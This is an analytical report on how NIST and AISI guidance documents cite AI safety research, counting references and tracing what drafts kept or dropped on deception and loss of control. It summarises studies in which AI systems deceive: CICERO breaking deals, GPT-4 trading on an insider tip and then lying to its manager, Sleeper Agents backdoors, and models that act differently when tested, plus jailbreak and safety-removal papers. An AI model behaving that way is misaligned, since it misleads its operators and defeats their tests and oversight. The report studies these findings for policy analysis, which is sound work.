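Although the passage on deceptive behaviour went, two papers on the subject are in the final's reference list.

In their 2024 survey *AI deception*, Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth, which avoids deciding whether a machine has intentions. They collected cases from earlier work, including Meta's CICERO, a system for playing the board game Diplomacy that made agreements with human players and then broke them. They argued that deceptive systems could help people commit fraud or interfere in elections, and could eventually make it harder for humans to keep control of AI. Most of the paper organises other people's findings, so its value as evidence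 depends on the individual cases.

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 acted as a trader at an imaginary firm that badly needed a profitable deal. GPT-4 was told that management disapproved of insider trading, then received an insider tip. In most runs it traded on the tip anyway, and then usually gave its manager a false reason for the trade. Nobody had instructed or trained it to lie, so the experiment usefully complements *Sleeper Agents*. But it was a simulation built around one temptation, and it doesn't show how often a model would behave like this in ordinary use.

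Both papers count as technical safety work under both the narrow and broad rules. Neither is linked in the first 40 pages of the final version, which contain all 12 risk descriptions and most of the suggested actions. The obvious place for a link is the sentence about whether models can deceive people, but no link on that page leads to either paper. Anyone tracing the references should also check the last few tables and Appendix A, on pages 41 to 53, before calling the papers unlinked references in the strict sense.

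They may be leftovers from the deleted passage on deception. Hurried revision often leaves such remnants, and this document has several. A footnote on page 3 still uses the draft's name for one risk, "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations", which had been changed to "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content". The same page refers readers to tables in Appendix B, but the table of contents lists Appendix B as the references.

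The draft's passage on deception linked to *Sleeper Agents*, and its first 12 pages contain no link to Park or Scheurer, so the draft does not support the simplest explanation. If it linked to them, it did so later, in the action tables or the appendices. Someone may instead have added them as general reading, or a commenter may have recommended them. The documents alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

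Both papers should be coded as background reading. Their citation does not show that NIST accepted their conclusions or based any advice on them. NIST disclaims endorsement near the front of the profile, stating that it mentions references "for information only".

Adding these two entries to the 67 linked sources raises the narrow safety share from 3 in 67 (4 per cent) to 5 in 69 (7 per cent). NIST's citations of research on AI deception appear in the reference list but not among the links in the risk descriptions, so someone who counted only those links could report that NIST cites no such research.

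### A link that does not support its sentence

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) does have a link, but it is in an odd place.

The paper, written by people from AI companies, universities and research institutes, proposes that developers test models for dangerous capabilities, such as being able to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people or help someone acquire weapons. It also proposes testing whether a model is inclined to use such capabilities to cause harm, which it calls alignment evaluation. Developers would use the results to decide whether to train or release a model and how well to protect it. The paper lists capabilities worth testing for and discusses some early examples of tests, but does not report new experiments.

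In the final profile, the link appears on page 10, in the description of information security. The extracted text doesn't show which words each link is attached to, but the order of the links narrows the possibilities. This one comes after a link about prompt injection and before one about AI's effect on cybersecurity. It also appears twice in a row, which suggests that the linked words run over a line break. The link fits the sentence in which Autio and colleagues write that, according to reports, language models "are already able to discover some vulnerabilities in systems" and write code to exploit them.

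Shevlane and colleagues describe finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as a capability that developers should test for, in wording very close to NIST's, but they do not report having found it in existing models. During drafting, a description of what a dangerous model might do seems to have become a statement of what models could already do.

The April draft had the same problem in two places. Autio and colleagues linked to the paper beside the cyber claim and again on page 5, apparently beside a claim that some models had generated instructions on how to manipulate people and conduct acts of terrorism. Shevlane and colleagues mention manipulation and terrorism as things that future systems might do. The final version omits the words about manipulation and terrorism and the link on page 5.

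The editors also improved the cyber sentence by changing "vulnerabilities" to "some vulnerabilities" and adding a link to Project Naptime, a June 2024 blog post by a Google security team. The team had given language models tools like those human security researchers use, and reported that the models became much better at finding flaws in test programs. The sentence is better supported in the final version than in the draft because the post provides real evidence for the claim, not because of Shevlane and colleagues.

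A coder should still record the Shevlane paper's function as evidence, because that is how NIST used it. A separate note should cover how well the paper supports NIST's point. Merging the two would hide the fact that NIST cited one of the main papers on testing for misalignment only to support a point about hacking, in a document that no longer discussed misalignment.

### Why the scope narrowed

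The final version explains at least some of this. One paragraph in the draft warned that some risks of generative AI are unknown and others hard to estimate, partly because the science of measuring AI safety is immature. Autio and colleagues kept that paragraph word for word and added to it. The profile now focuses on risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" and does not consider speculative risks that more advanced future systems might pose, though later updates may add risks.

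A rule like this makes sense for two reasons. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be, and nobody can put a sensible probability on the behaviour of a system that does not exist. The profile is also for organisations of every kind, and most of what a hospital buying a chatbot can address is problems like false medical summaries, with little it can do about the goals of a hypothetical future model.

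The drafting process contributed to the same result. Autio and colleagues explain that the public working group behind the profile limited itself to four topics: governance, the origin of digital content, testing before deployment, and incident disclosure. The suggested actions mostly address those topics. The deadline in Executive Order 14110 left under two months between the end of public comments and publication.

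Because of the profile's narrower scope, its 12 risks do not include loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. An organisation that used the profile as a checklist would have no obvious heading for a system that concealed its actions from its operators, although it would have headings for copyright infringement and emotional attachment to chatbots.

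The absence of loss of control is more noticeable because one of NIST's sources discusses it. In a footnote, Autio and colleagues suggest sorting the 12 risks into malfunctions, misuse and wider effects on society, a scheme they credit in part to the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which the UK government published in May 2024. The *International Scientific Report* includes loss of control among the risks from malfunctions, while making clear that experts disagree about how likely it is. Another footnote, present in both versions, quotes part of the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model but leaves out the order's examples of serious risks, one of which is a model that evades human control through deception.

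The evidence rule also does not seem to justify every cut. The passage on chemical and biological weapons begins with "In the future", and Autio and colleagues acknowledge there that some of the capabilities they describe are beyond existing tools, but they kept the risk and recommended monitoring it. Deception had at least as much experimental support. Hubinger and colleagues had shown that it could survive safety training, and Scheurer and colleagues had seen it in a model that many companies were already using.

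Both experiments were artificial. Hubinger and colleagues built the deception in, and Scheurer and colleagues designed a scenario to provoke it, so neither shows that deployed systems were misleading their operators in 2024. NIST could fairly defend its priorities by citing these limits and arguing that chemical and biological weapons would be so destructive that even a small increase in risk deserves attention. But the same reasoning about severity applies to loss of control, and the profile doesn't explain why it treats the two differently.

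The final version has some use for someone who worries about control. Autio and colleagues advise organisations to plan for halting the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk, and to make sure they can deactivate systems when necessary. They recommend using interpretability methods to check that a system's decisions match its intended purpose. They also suggest testing whether "the model may misuse" dangerous information or cyber capabilities, which, read literally, treats the model as the misuser. These measures would help against a system with bad goals as well as against an ordinary fault. But an organisation has to know about the danger of bad goals before it will think to use the measures against it.

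Leaving out the distant future was defensible in a practical guide, but deleting the paragraph on deception was harder to defend, because that paragraph accurately described an experiment researchers had already carried out. The subject also didn't stay speculative for long, as NIST's October 2026 practices for incidents with AI agents show.

The change of administration cannot explain these differences, because the same president was in office when the draft and final versions of the profile were released in 2024. If a NIST document from 2025 or later contains less about deception or misalignment, readers would first need to check whether that material had already been removed by July 2024.

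## Tracing the two drafts on misuse risk

On 26 July 2024, the day NIST published the final generative AI profile, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) released the first draft of NIST AI 800-1. The profile is for any organisation that uses generative AI, but AI 800-1 is mainly for the companies that develop large general-purpose models. These companies can test and change their models directly, so AISI had more reason to cite technical research.

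Under the broad rule, safety research makes up a little over a third of the outside sources in both drafts. Most of it is about how people might misuse or attack a model, and very little is about how a model might act against its operators' wishes.

### What AISI asks developers to do

In its second draft, from January 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) sets seven objectives. Under each, it suggests practices and lists records that developers could keep to show what they did. The table gives the objectives and the endnotes that fall under each.

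| Objective | What the developer does | Endnotes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Predicts what the model will be able to do and who might misuse it | 18–19 |
| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | Matches safeguards to the expected abilities | 20 |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorized access | Guards against theft of the weights | 21–24 |
| 4. Measure misuse risk | Tests the model's abilities and attacks its safeguards | 25 |
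| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployments | Adds safeguards, then decides whether and how to release | 26–27 |
| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | Watches for misuse and rewards people who report flaws | 28–32 |
| 7. Disclose misuse risk management practices | Publishes test results, safeguards and incidents | 33–40 |

The work starts before training, when the developer looks at similar models already in use, which AISI calls proxy models, to predict what the new one will be able to do. It then writes threat profiles. Each one describes who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and the harm that would follow.

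For each profile, the developer estimates the marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds beyond what the same person could already do with a search engine or an older model. A model that explains something found in any textbook adds little risk, even if the subject is alarming.

The later objectives use those estimates. If a stolen copy would be dangerous, the developer should secure the weights before building the model. The developer should then test the finished model, have a red team try to get past the safeguards, and delay or restrict the release if too much risk remains.

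Endnotes 1 to 17 come before the first objective. Many of them support a list of "key challenges", where AISI cites research as evidence that misuse risk is hard to predict and measure. Under the objectives, AISI more often cites research for a method or an example.

In the second draft, the objective on testing, Objective 4, oddly has only one endnote, which cites the paper by Casper and colleagues on auditors' access. The same objective had four sources in the July draft, three of them about inexpensive tests that could show a model lacks dangerous abilities. AISI dropped two of those three and moved the other to the cyber appendix. Most of the research the second draft cites on how to run a test is now outside the main text.

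### The count

The July draft has 55 references to sources outside government and 8 to government sources. The January draft has 87 outside sources and about 40 government ones. Its endnotes include all 87 outside sources except a Google report on ransomware, which appears only in footnote xvii.

These totals depend on some counting choices. Two editions of a company's policy count as two references, and so do RAND's report on securing model weights and the short brief based on it. Each source counts toward the part of the document that cites it first. One entry in endnote 48 is a web address with no author or title, so it counts as a source but not as safety research.

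| Part of the document | Outside sources | Safety, broad rule | Safety, narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **July 2024 draft** | 55 | 19 (35 per cent) | 4 (7 per cent) |
| **January 2025 draft** | 87 | 32 (37 per cent) | 7 (8 per cent) |
| Main text | 38 | 15 (39 per cent) | 5 (13 per cent) |
| Appendices A–C | 12 | 5 (42 per cent) | 2 (17 per cent) |
| Chemical and biological appendix | 7 | 4 (57 per cent) | 0 |
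| Cyber appendix | 30 | 8 (27 per cent) | 0 |

These are the 32 safety references in the January draft, mostly by first author:

- **Main text:** Anwar, Upadhayay, Zou, Mouton, Nevo (the report), Carlini, Casper, Jin, Nasr, Phuong, McGregor, Turri, METR on improvements after training, Anthropic's addendum on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4 system card.
- **Appendices A–C:** Thiel, Yuan, Henderson, Lynch and Qi.
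- **Chemical and biological appendix:** OpenAI's study of biological threat creation, its o1 system card, the blog post on its CBRN tests, and Nevo (the brief).
- **Cyber appendix:** Heiding, Zhang, Shao, Turtayev, Abramovich, Glazunov, METR on elicitation, and OpenAI's report on influence and cyber operations.

The seven that also count under the narrow rule are Anwar, Upadhayay, Zou, Jin, Phuong, Yuan and Qi.

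One coder assigned these codes, mostly from titles and the citing passages, so they are a first pass. The hardest cases are frameworks for organisations, such as an incident response plan, and tools or benchmarks whose makers may not have had safety in mind. A generous coder who accepted these cases would get about 45 per cent for the July draft and 52 per cent for the January draft, while a strict coder who rejected the audit paper, the RAND work on model weights and the two papers on recording incidents would get 27 and 31 per cent.

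Under all three codings the second draft has a slightly higher share, but the difference is too small to carry much weight.

### What AISI kept, dropped and added

AISI kept 39 of the July draft's 55 outside sources, dropped 16 and added 48.

Ten of the 16 dropped sources are company policies. In July, AISI cited four companies' frameworks for handling dangerous models beside its advice to document threat profiles, and six companies' safety policies beside its advice to document misuse monitoring. By January, AISI had removed all ten and revised the advice. The second draft does cite an announcement of Anthropic's updated scaling policy, but for a different purpose.

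These cuts affect the safety share because company policies count as outside sources but not as research. Without the ten policies, the July draft's share would have been 19 in 45, or 42 per cent. The fairest comparison excludes the January draft's two new appendices on particular dangers, which makes its share 20 in 50, or 40 per cent. AISI had added a net total of one safety reference to the general guidance and removed many corporate documents, so the rise from July's published 35 per cent could be mistaken for growing interest in safety research.

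AISI dropped only two safety references altogether. One was a framework by Barrett and colleagues for combining inexpensive benchmarks with red-teaming. The other was the WMDP benchmark by Li and colleagues, a set of questions that tests for knowledge useful in building weapons. Surprisingly, AISI dropped WMDP just as it added a long appendix on chemical and biological misuse, and it gave no reason.

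AISI also cut a link to a paper on risk thresholds by Koessler and colleagues because it replaced the recommendation that the paper supported. The July draft recommended that developers set a risk threshold for each threat profile, while the January draft advises them to match safeguards to abilities and consider the organisation's tolerance for risk. AISI softened its advice on models too dangerous to protect as well. The July draft includes the option to "not develop the model at all", but the January draft mentions only significant changes of plan, including delay.

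The additions mostly follow the changes NIST announced with the second draft. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists a new appendix on measurement, the two appendices on particular dangers, more material for open models and the supply chain, and a stronger emphasis on marginal risk. That emphasis is visible in the notes, where AISI mentions the paper by Kapoor and colleagues on open models, one of its sources on marginal risk, three times in the July draft and five times in the January draft.

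### Two appendices with different sources

The two new appendices fill 28 of the second draft's 64 numbered pages and add 37 of its 87 outside sources. None of those 37 sources qualifies under the narrow rule.

In the chemical and biological appendix, AISI relies on government sources to describe the threat and on outside research to describe testing. The part on identifying threats cites the Department of Homeland Security, federal policy on dangerous biological research and NIST's definitions. Its only outside source is a report by Rose and colleagues on how AI might affect biological misuse. AISI explains that federal agencies have sensitive information about attackers that companies lack.

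The part on evaluation describes four kinds of test. A benchmark is a set of hundreds or thousands of questions for the model to answer. In an assistant task, the model produces something longer, such as a laboratory protocol, which experts then mark. In an expert assessment, specialists question the model freely. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who don't. AISI considers uplift studies generally more reliable than expert assessment, since they measure what people manage to do, and it cites the experiments by RAND and OpenAI as examples.

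Neither of those two experiments found a statistically significant effect, but a study with few participants could miss a real one. AISI also recommends samples large enough to rule out a worrying effect, and a close look at the best performers, because a few people who gain a lot could be dangerous even if the average hardly changes. It cites no source for either recommendation.

The cyber appendix has the lowest share of safety research. Half of its 30 outside sources are about ordinary cybersecurity, including news stories about the NotPetya and WannaCry attacks, a list of attackers' techniques and estimates of the cost of cybercrime. AISI needed this background to explain who attacks computers and how, so the low share is weak evidence about its interest in the subject. Safety research makes up 1 of 16 outside sources in the part about identifying cyber risk and 6 of 11 in the part about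 evaluating models.

AISI also works through an example of how to estimate cyber risk. Suppose a model automates a task that takes up 20 per cent of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 0.8 times as long, so the attacker can make 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm rises in proportion, the model adds

misuse risk = (1.25 × baseline) − baseline = 0.25 × baseline.

AISI warns that the real effect is unlikely to be so simple. The figure would be lower if the extra targets were harder to break into, or higher if cheaper attacks attracted more criminals.

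The baseline uses cited estimates of the cost of cybercrime, but AISI invented the 20 per cent for the example and cites no study measuring how much time a model saves a real attacker. A developer following the method would have to supply that number from its own tests or from expert opinion.

### What the citations do

#### Evidence that risk is hard to measure

AISI cites Anwar and colleagues' long survey of 18 open problems, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, in endnotes 2 and 15. At endnote 2, AISI writes that fast progress makes it hard to understand what models can do. At endnote 15, it warns that a model's performance on one task "may not provide reliable evidence of its performance on others", even when the tasks look alike.

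Both mentions cite the survey as evidence, and both also appear in the July draft. AISI gives no page or chapter, so the citations are tedious to check in such a long work. The survey's title contains the word "alignment", but AISI uses it only to support points about measurement. A funder could fairly report that the draft cites the survey, but not that AISI adopted its agenda for alignment research.

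In July, AISI wrote that methods for evaluating safeguards were immature. In the second draft, in January, it added that the safeguards themselves are often brittle. Endnote 16 supports this claim with a paper by Upadhayay and Behzadan and another by Zou and colleagues, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Both papers show that changes to a prompt can make a model comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse.

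Zou and colleagues published their paper a year before the July draft, so AISI could have cited it then. AISI added it in the January draft because it wanted to say something different, and the new sentence is stronger and better supported than the old one.

#### Evidence that tests go out of date

In endnote 26, AISI cites two works on how much people can improve a model after its developer has finished training it. One, by Davidson and colleagues, states its finding in its title, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The other is by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own.

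AISI uses them to support its suggestion of a margin of safety between the risk estimated before release and the risk expected in real use. A developer might test a model in March and find it safe enough, but by June its users may have connected it to better tools and found prompts that draw out more of its capabilities. The March result would then understate the risk.

Endnote 101 also cites METR, for its guidelines on elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model is capable of. The guidelines explain how to do this without spoiling the test. AISI recommends that testers try prompts and tools on practice tasks, read the transcripts to see why the model failed, fix what they can, and run the best version on a separate set of tasks. If they tuned the system on the test tasks, a good score might show only that they had fitted it to those questions.

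Among the outside research in the draft, this work has one of the clearest effects on the advice, because following the recommendation would change how a tester works.

#### An example of openness

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports tests of Google's Gemini models for persuasion and deception, cyber attacks, the ability to spread to other computers, and the ability to reason about themselves. AISI cites it in endnote 33, under Objective 7, beside advice to publish the methods and results of evaluations, though it would have been a natural source for Objective 4. The same note lists documents about Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.

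The citation's function is therefore "example". AISI was pointing to developers who had published their tests, and the citation doesn't show that AISI accepted the results or recommended the tests. The paper counts under the narrow rule because much of it is about deception and autonomy, but AISI uses none of that material.

AISI also uses Anthropic's scaling policy as an example. It suggests that developers forecast how a model's performance may improve as tools get better, and cites the announcement of the policy's 2024 update in endnote 74. This citation about forecasting doesn't show that AISI endorsed the policy's commitments.

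#### AISI's own tests

In the chemical and biological appendix, AISI cites its tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 twice each, in endnotes 68, 69, 72 and 73. The first two endnotes support a point about questions much simpler than the dangerous task. A model that fails them probably can't do the dangerous task either, but AISI reports that the best models often match human experts on such questions, so passing them no longer gives a developer much information.

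The second pair supports advice to give models the tools a scientist would use. In pilot studies with its British counterpart, AISI found that models did better on DNA and protein tasks when they could run code and use biology software. A test without those tools would have understated the models' abilities. AISI cites the Claude test again in endnote 103 of the cyber appendix to support the point that extra computing power during a test can improve a model's results.

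These are government sources, so the safety share excludes them. The exclusion matters here because these are among the few places where the writers relied on their own agency's experiments. If AISI's successor publishes no tests, a future edition will have less of this evidence, and the loss won't appear in the safety share.

#### Citations that fit badly

Appendix B lists ways to reduce misuse, but some of its sources support the advice less directly than their placement suggests. For example, AISI recommends "unlearning", which means removing harmful knowledge from a trained model, and cites a paper by Lynch and colleagues on how to check whether unlearning has worked. The paper is useful to developers, but it isn't evidence that unlearning works. AISI partly addresses this by warning above the table that the effectiveness of such measures varies widely.

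The advice to build software that detects misuse cites only Bommasani's *Ecosystem graphs*, a paper about mapping how datasets, models and applications depend on one another. The citation was in the July draft and stayed in the revision, so neither AISI's staff nor the experts who commented seem to have got it changed.

### What the scope keeps out

Both drafts quote the definition of a dual-use foundation model from Biden's Executive Order 14110, including its example of a model that permits the evasion of human control through deception. This could describe a model that hides its actions from the people in charge of it.

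Of the definition's examples, the guidance covers only the other two, weapons and cyber attacks. It also covers sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. AISI defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm. Both drafts exclude accidental harm to public safety, the July draft in an endnote and the January draft in footnote vii. If a model deceived its developers because of a fault in its training, that would not count as misuse, since nobody had chosen to misuse the model.

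The introduction to AISI's July draft listed models that "aid deception and obfuscation" among the ways people could misuse AI. This wording changed the meaning of the legal definition, because a model that "aids" deception helps a person deceive. In January, AISI removed those words from the list, leaving evasion of human control only in the quoted definition.

AISI mentions accidents again only in the chemical and biological appendix, where it suggests that developers might also consider unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise. In that case, the person still makes the mistake, and the model does what its user asks.

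Of the seven references that count under the narrow rule, five are about whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests when someone tries to persuade or retrain it to comply, or about how to make it refuse more reliably. The other two are the survey by Anwar and colleagues and the tests by Phuong and colleagues, which AISI cites for other reasons. None of the 87 outside sources is mainly about models that deceive their developers, models that learn the wrong goals in training, or ways to keep control of a system that resists correction. *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues, does not appear, nor do the Park and Scheurer papers on deception that NIST listed in the generative AI profile.

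A narrow scope has advantages. Developers can't yet plan for a model with hidden aims the way they can for a criminal who wants help with ransomware, and guidance that tried to cover both might do neither well. AISI says that it leaves out other important risks, and refers readers to the AI RMF and the generative AI profile.

But that referral doesn't work for loss of control, which neither document covers. NIST had deleted the profile's passage on misaligned goals before publishing the final version. AISI's endnotes, however, link to the profile's April 2024 draft, so a developer who followed the link would read about *Sleeper Agents* in a version that NIST had replaced six months earlier.

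Some of the excluded research is relevant even to deliberate misuse. Objective 4 depends on tests that show what a model can do. AISI acknowledges that these tests can underestimate a model, which it attributes to the testers' limited time and skill. A model could also do badly because it behaves differently when it detects a test. Hubinger and colleagues trained models that would have passed any test that didn't include their trigger. If a model can hide a dangerous ability from its developer, the developer will also misjudge what a criminal could do with it. Citing this work would have improved the guidance without going beyond its scope.

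### Where the guidance stands

The guidance's last confirmed status in the public record is a second public draft with a closed comment period. According to Digital Policy Alert, the first consultation ran from 8 August to 9 September 2024. AISI released the second draft on 15 January 2025, and NIST accepted comments until 15 March.

Five days after the release, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which AISI had named as one of its grounds for writing the guidance. AISI had also named the National AI Initiative Act, which the revocation did not affect, and a national security memorandum from October 2024. When NIST updated its page about the draft on 4 February 2025, it was still inviting comments until the original deadline.

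What happened after March 2025 is less clear. NIST's page lists no final version, but it was last updated in February, so it couldn't have listed a later one. A December 2025 copy of Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists the close of comments as the latest event, with no final version, withdrawal or replacement. That is weak evidence that nothing had happened by then, because a tracker can miss an announcement, and this one still gave the current status as "in consultation" nine months after the consultation had ended by its own timeline.

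AI 800-1 should therefore not be called a NIST standard or finished federal guidance, and this evidence does not show that the Trump administration withdrew it. A citation should give the full label, "initial public draft" or "second public draft", because the sources differ so much between the two. AISI warns in both new appendices that their section numbers may not match the main text, so even the second draft was some way from finished. Anyone who needs the document's present status should look it up in NIST's publication database and record the date.

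## Comparing NIST's references before and after January 2025

None of the NIST documents traced so far has versions from both before and after 20 January 2025, so the comparison needs another document. The best candidate is NIST AI 100-2, a long guide to attacks on machine learning that has editions from January 2024 and March 2025.

In the parts of the two reference lists compared below, NIST kept 94 per cent of the works it had cited and added 33 more, including *Sleeper Agents*, the deception experiment that had disappeared from the generative AI profile. This is good evidence that nobody purged safety research from the list before publication, but much weaker evidence of what NIST has wanted to cite since January 2025, because the authors seem to have gathered nearly all their sources in 2024.

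### Setting up the comparison

1. Pair documents of the same kind from the same body. Two editions of one document make the best pair. If there is only one edition, use two documents that do the same job, such as two reports of tests on AI models.
2. Match the references by title. Entry numbers change between editions, and other identifiers can be wrong.
3. Work out how much of the old list survived, then code the additions separately.
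4. Compare shares as well as totals.
5. Record changes in wording separately from changes in references.

The third step uses a simple measure:

retention = works cited in both editions / works cited in the first edition

Retention is useful because a safety share can stay the same even when many references are replaced. If an editor replaced ten papers on deception with ten on data theft, the safety share under the broad rule would not change, but retention would fall.

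Wording and references need separate records because either can change without the other. An editor can replace "safety" with "security" throughout a document and keep every source. The generative AI profile still contains the word "deceive" but no longer links to the deception experiment.

### The two editions of AI 100-2

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. An attacker might alter a stop sign so that a car's software reads it as a speed limit sign, plant bad examples in training data, or get a chatbot to reveal private text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) sorts these attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It also describes defences. The revised edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) covers the same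 field and has two new authors alongside the original four.

Oprea and Vassilev (2023) released a first draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* for comment on 8 March 2023, with a deadline of 30 September. NIST labels the finished edition "e2023", but its editorial board approved it on 2 January 2024. The board approved the second edition, "e2025", on 20 March 2025, two months into the new administration.

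NIST posted a corrected PDF of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) on 1 April 2025 with updated author affiliations, and in June it noted an error on page x, according to the publication's web page. The error does not affect the references because page x contains part of an index of attacks. The count below uses the corrected PDF.

#### How many references there are

The 2024 edition has 354 numbered references to 348 different works, since six works appear twice. Five of the 348 are government documents, including the AI RMF and Biden's Executive Order 14110.

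The 2025 reference list is about a quarter longer. Vassilev and colleagues cite the same four papers on fooling cameras and face recognition in both introductions. The last of the four is number 277 in the first edition's alphabetical list and number 349 in the second's, an increase of 26 per cent up to that point. If the rest of the list grew at the same rate, the second edition would have around 440 references.

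The detailed comparison covers the entries from Athalye to Jabbari, which make up 37 per cent of the 2024 list.

| Athalye to Jabbari | January 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered entries | 131 | 157 |
| Different works | 127 | 154 |
| Works from outside government | 125 | 152 |
| Safety references, broad rule | 100 (80 per cent) | 122 (80 per cent) |
| Safety references, narrow rule | 2 (2 per cent) | 7 (5 per cent) |

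One coder assigned these codes, mostly from titles. The doubtful cases under the broad rule are mainly papers on how models memorise data and how to make them forget it. Rejecting about ten of these would lower both shares to a little under three-quarters.

The broad share is so high because the whole document is about attacking and protecting AI systems, and research on that counts as technical safety work. The share would stay high under almost any administration unless NIST changed the document's subject. The sources that don't count as safety work are mostly general machine-learning papers, older work on database privacy, and news stories.

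The narrow count is more sensitive, but the stretch of the alphabet from Athalye to Jabbari understates it for 2024. In the full 2024 list, 12 works clearly meet the narrow rule, or 3.5 per cent of the 343 from outside government. Nine are about jailbreaks or ways of removing a model's safety training. The other three are a survey of alignment research by Ji and colleagues, tests of whether AI agents can carry out autonomous tasks by Kinniment and colleagues, and a paper on evaluating extreme risks by Shevlane and colleagues. Only two of the 12 fall within the stretch, because many of the jailbreak researchers have names later in the alphabet, such as Shen, Wei and Zou. A count of the two full lists could therefore show a smaller proportional rise.

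#### What NIST dropped

Of the 127 works in the stretch, 120 survived into the second edition, so retention is 94 per cent. The seven that NIST dropped are:

- a Google policy on prohibited uses of generative AI
- an IBM web guide to the risks of large models
- a news story about a ChatGPT bug that exposed users' conversation histories
- a US government glossary of security terms
- a report on the cyber attack on Ukraine's power grid
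- a paper on using a language-model design to recognise images
- a paper on attacking language software with characters that readers cannot see.

Only the last item on the list is technical safety work, and it does not meet the narrow rule. The list looks like routine cleanup, since the edition has newer material on attacks against language models, and a glossary would be an unlikely place to start removing AI safety.

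Four papers in this stretch of references are about the fairness of machine-learning systems, including one on the trade-off between accuracy, robustness and fairness. NIST kept all four, which is a useful check because fairness was a more obvious political target in early 2025 than data poisoning.

#### What NIST added

Vassilev and colleagues added 33 works, 32 of them from outside government. The other is an announcement by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency.

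| Subject of the new works | Number |
|---|---|
| Poisoned data, backdoors and other hidden behaviour | 6 |
| Jailbreaks, refusals and the removal of safety training | 5 |
| Tools, benchmarks and overviews | 5 |
| Prompt injection and the security of agents | 4 |
| Private data and stolen models | 3 |
| **Technical safety work, broad rule** | **23** |
| Other outside sources | 9 |
| Government | 1 |

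Two of these decisions were difficult. The count includes a blog post by Kai Greshake on defences against prompt injection and leaves out an index of how transparent AI companies are about their models. Reversing either decision would change the total by one.

Some of the additions follow from the second edition's new sections on the security of agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks) and on benchmarks for vulnerabilities. AgentDojo, a test environment for attacks on agents, fits both sections, as does some of the work that does not count as safety research, such as two surveys of systems made up of several language models.

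Five additions meet the narrow rule:

- *JailbreakBench*, by Chao and colleagues, is a standard test of how well models resist jailbreaks.
- *BadLlama*, by Gade and colleagues, describes a cheap way to remove the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2.
- *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, by Halawi and colleagues, is about customers who secretly train a model to do harm, and why such training is hard to prevent.
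- *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, sets out research problems, including how to align models with human aims.
- *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues, is the deception experiment described earlier.

The paper reappeared in a NIST publication, AI 100-2, eight months after it disappeared from the profile and under a different president. It would be unsafe to conclude from the profile alone that NIST had lost interest in the experiment, or from AI 100-2 alone that the new administration had taken it up.

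The taxonomy's subject better explains why the 2025 list includes Hubinger and colleagues' experiment. Vassilev and colleagues exclude design flaws that cause failures when nobody is attacking the system, so their taxonomy covers a backdoor planted by an attacker but not a model that picks up bad aims by accident. The experiment is relevant to both cases because it planted deception in a model. Its inclusion therefore does not show that NIST had accepted the wider concern about misaligned goals. A coder should find the passage that cites the experiment before recording the citation's function.

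#### Errors that a program would make

The new edition gives many of its references a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code for a publication. Matching references by DOI can cause errors because the entry for *Sleeper Agents* has the DOI of another paper in the list, an unrelated one on planning by language models. A program that merged entries with the same DOI could delete *Sleeper Agents*, which is new in this edition. A 2019 paper on training methods and a 2024 paper on how society can adapt to AI are mixed up in a similar way.

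Differences in how the two editions list papers can also make old references look new. Google's paper on its Gemini models is under T for "Team" in the first edition and near the end of E in the second, apparently because someone shortened the author list to "Gemini Team et al." Anyone comparing only part of the alphabet could record it as new. The second edition lists a paper by Cohen and colleagues twice, while the first lists it once, so the duplicate could be counted as new.

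### What happened to the wording

The word "safety" became more prominent in the 2025 edition of AI 100-2. In the executive summary of the 2024 edition, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that machine learning "introduces additional security and privacy challenges". In the 2025 summary, they wrote of attacks on systems' "security, privacy, and safety". The 2025 edition also added an index of attacks, with an entry for "Misaligned Outputs".

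One passage, by contrast, dropped the word "bias". Its example of a problem outside the report's scope was "data or algorithm biases" in 2024 and inaccuracy in 2025. The change might reflect the politics of the moment, but it might equally be an editor's choice while rewriting the paragraph. The four fairness papers are still cited, which makes a deliberate attempt to remove the subject less likely. Wording and references need separate records because only the wording changed here.

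Neither edition lists "safety" as a keyword, so a keyword search for that term would miss both, even though most of their references count as safety research under the broad rule. The main keyword changes in 2025 were the addition of "abuse" and the removal of "trojan attack", "backdoor attack" and "data modality".

The title page lists Maia Hamin, one of the two new authors, under the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The other, Xander Davies, worked for the institute's British counterpart. When NIST corrected the affiliations in April 2025, the American institute still had "Safety" in its name. It was renamed CAISI two months later.

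### The political instructions

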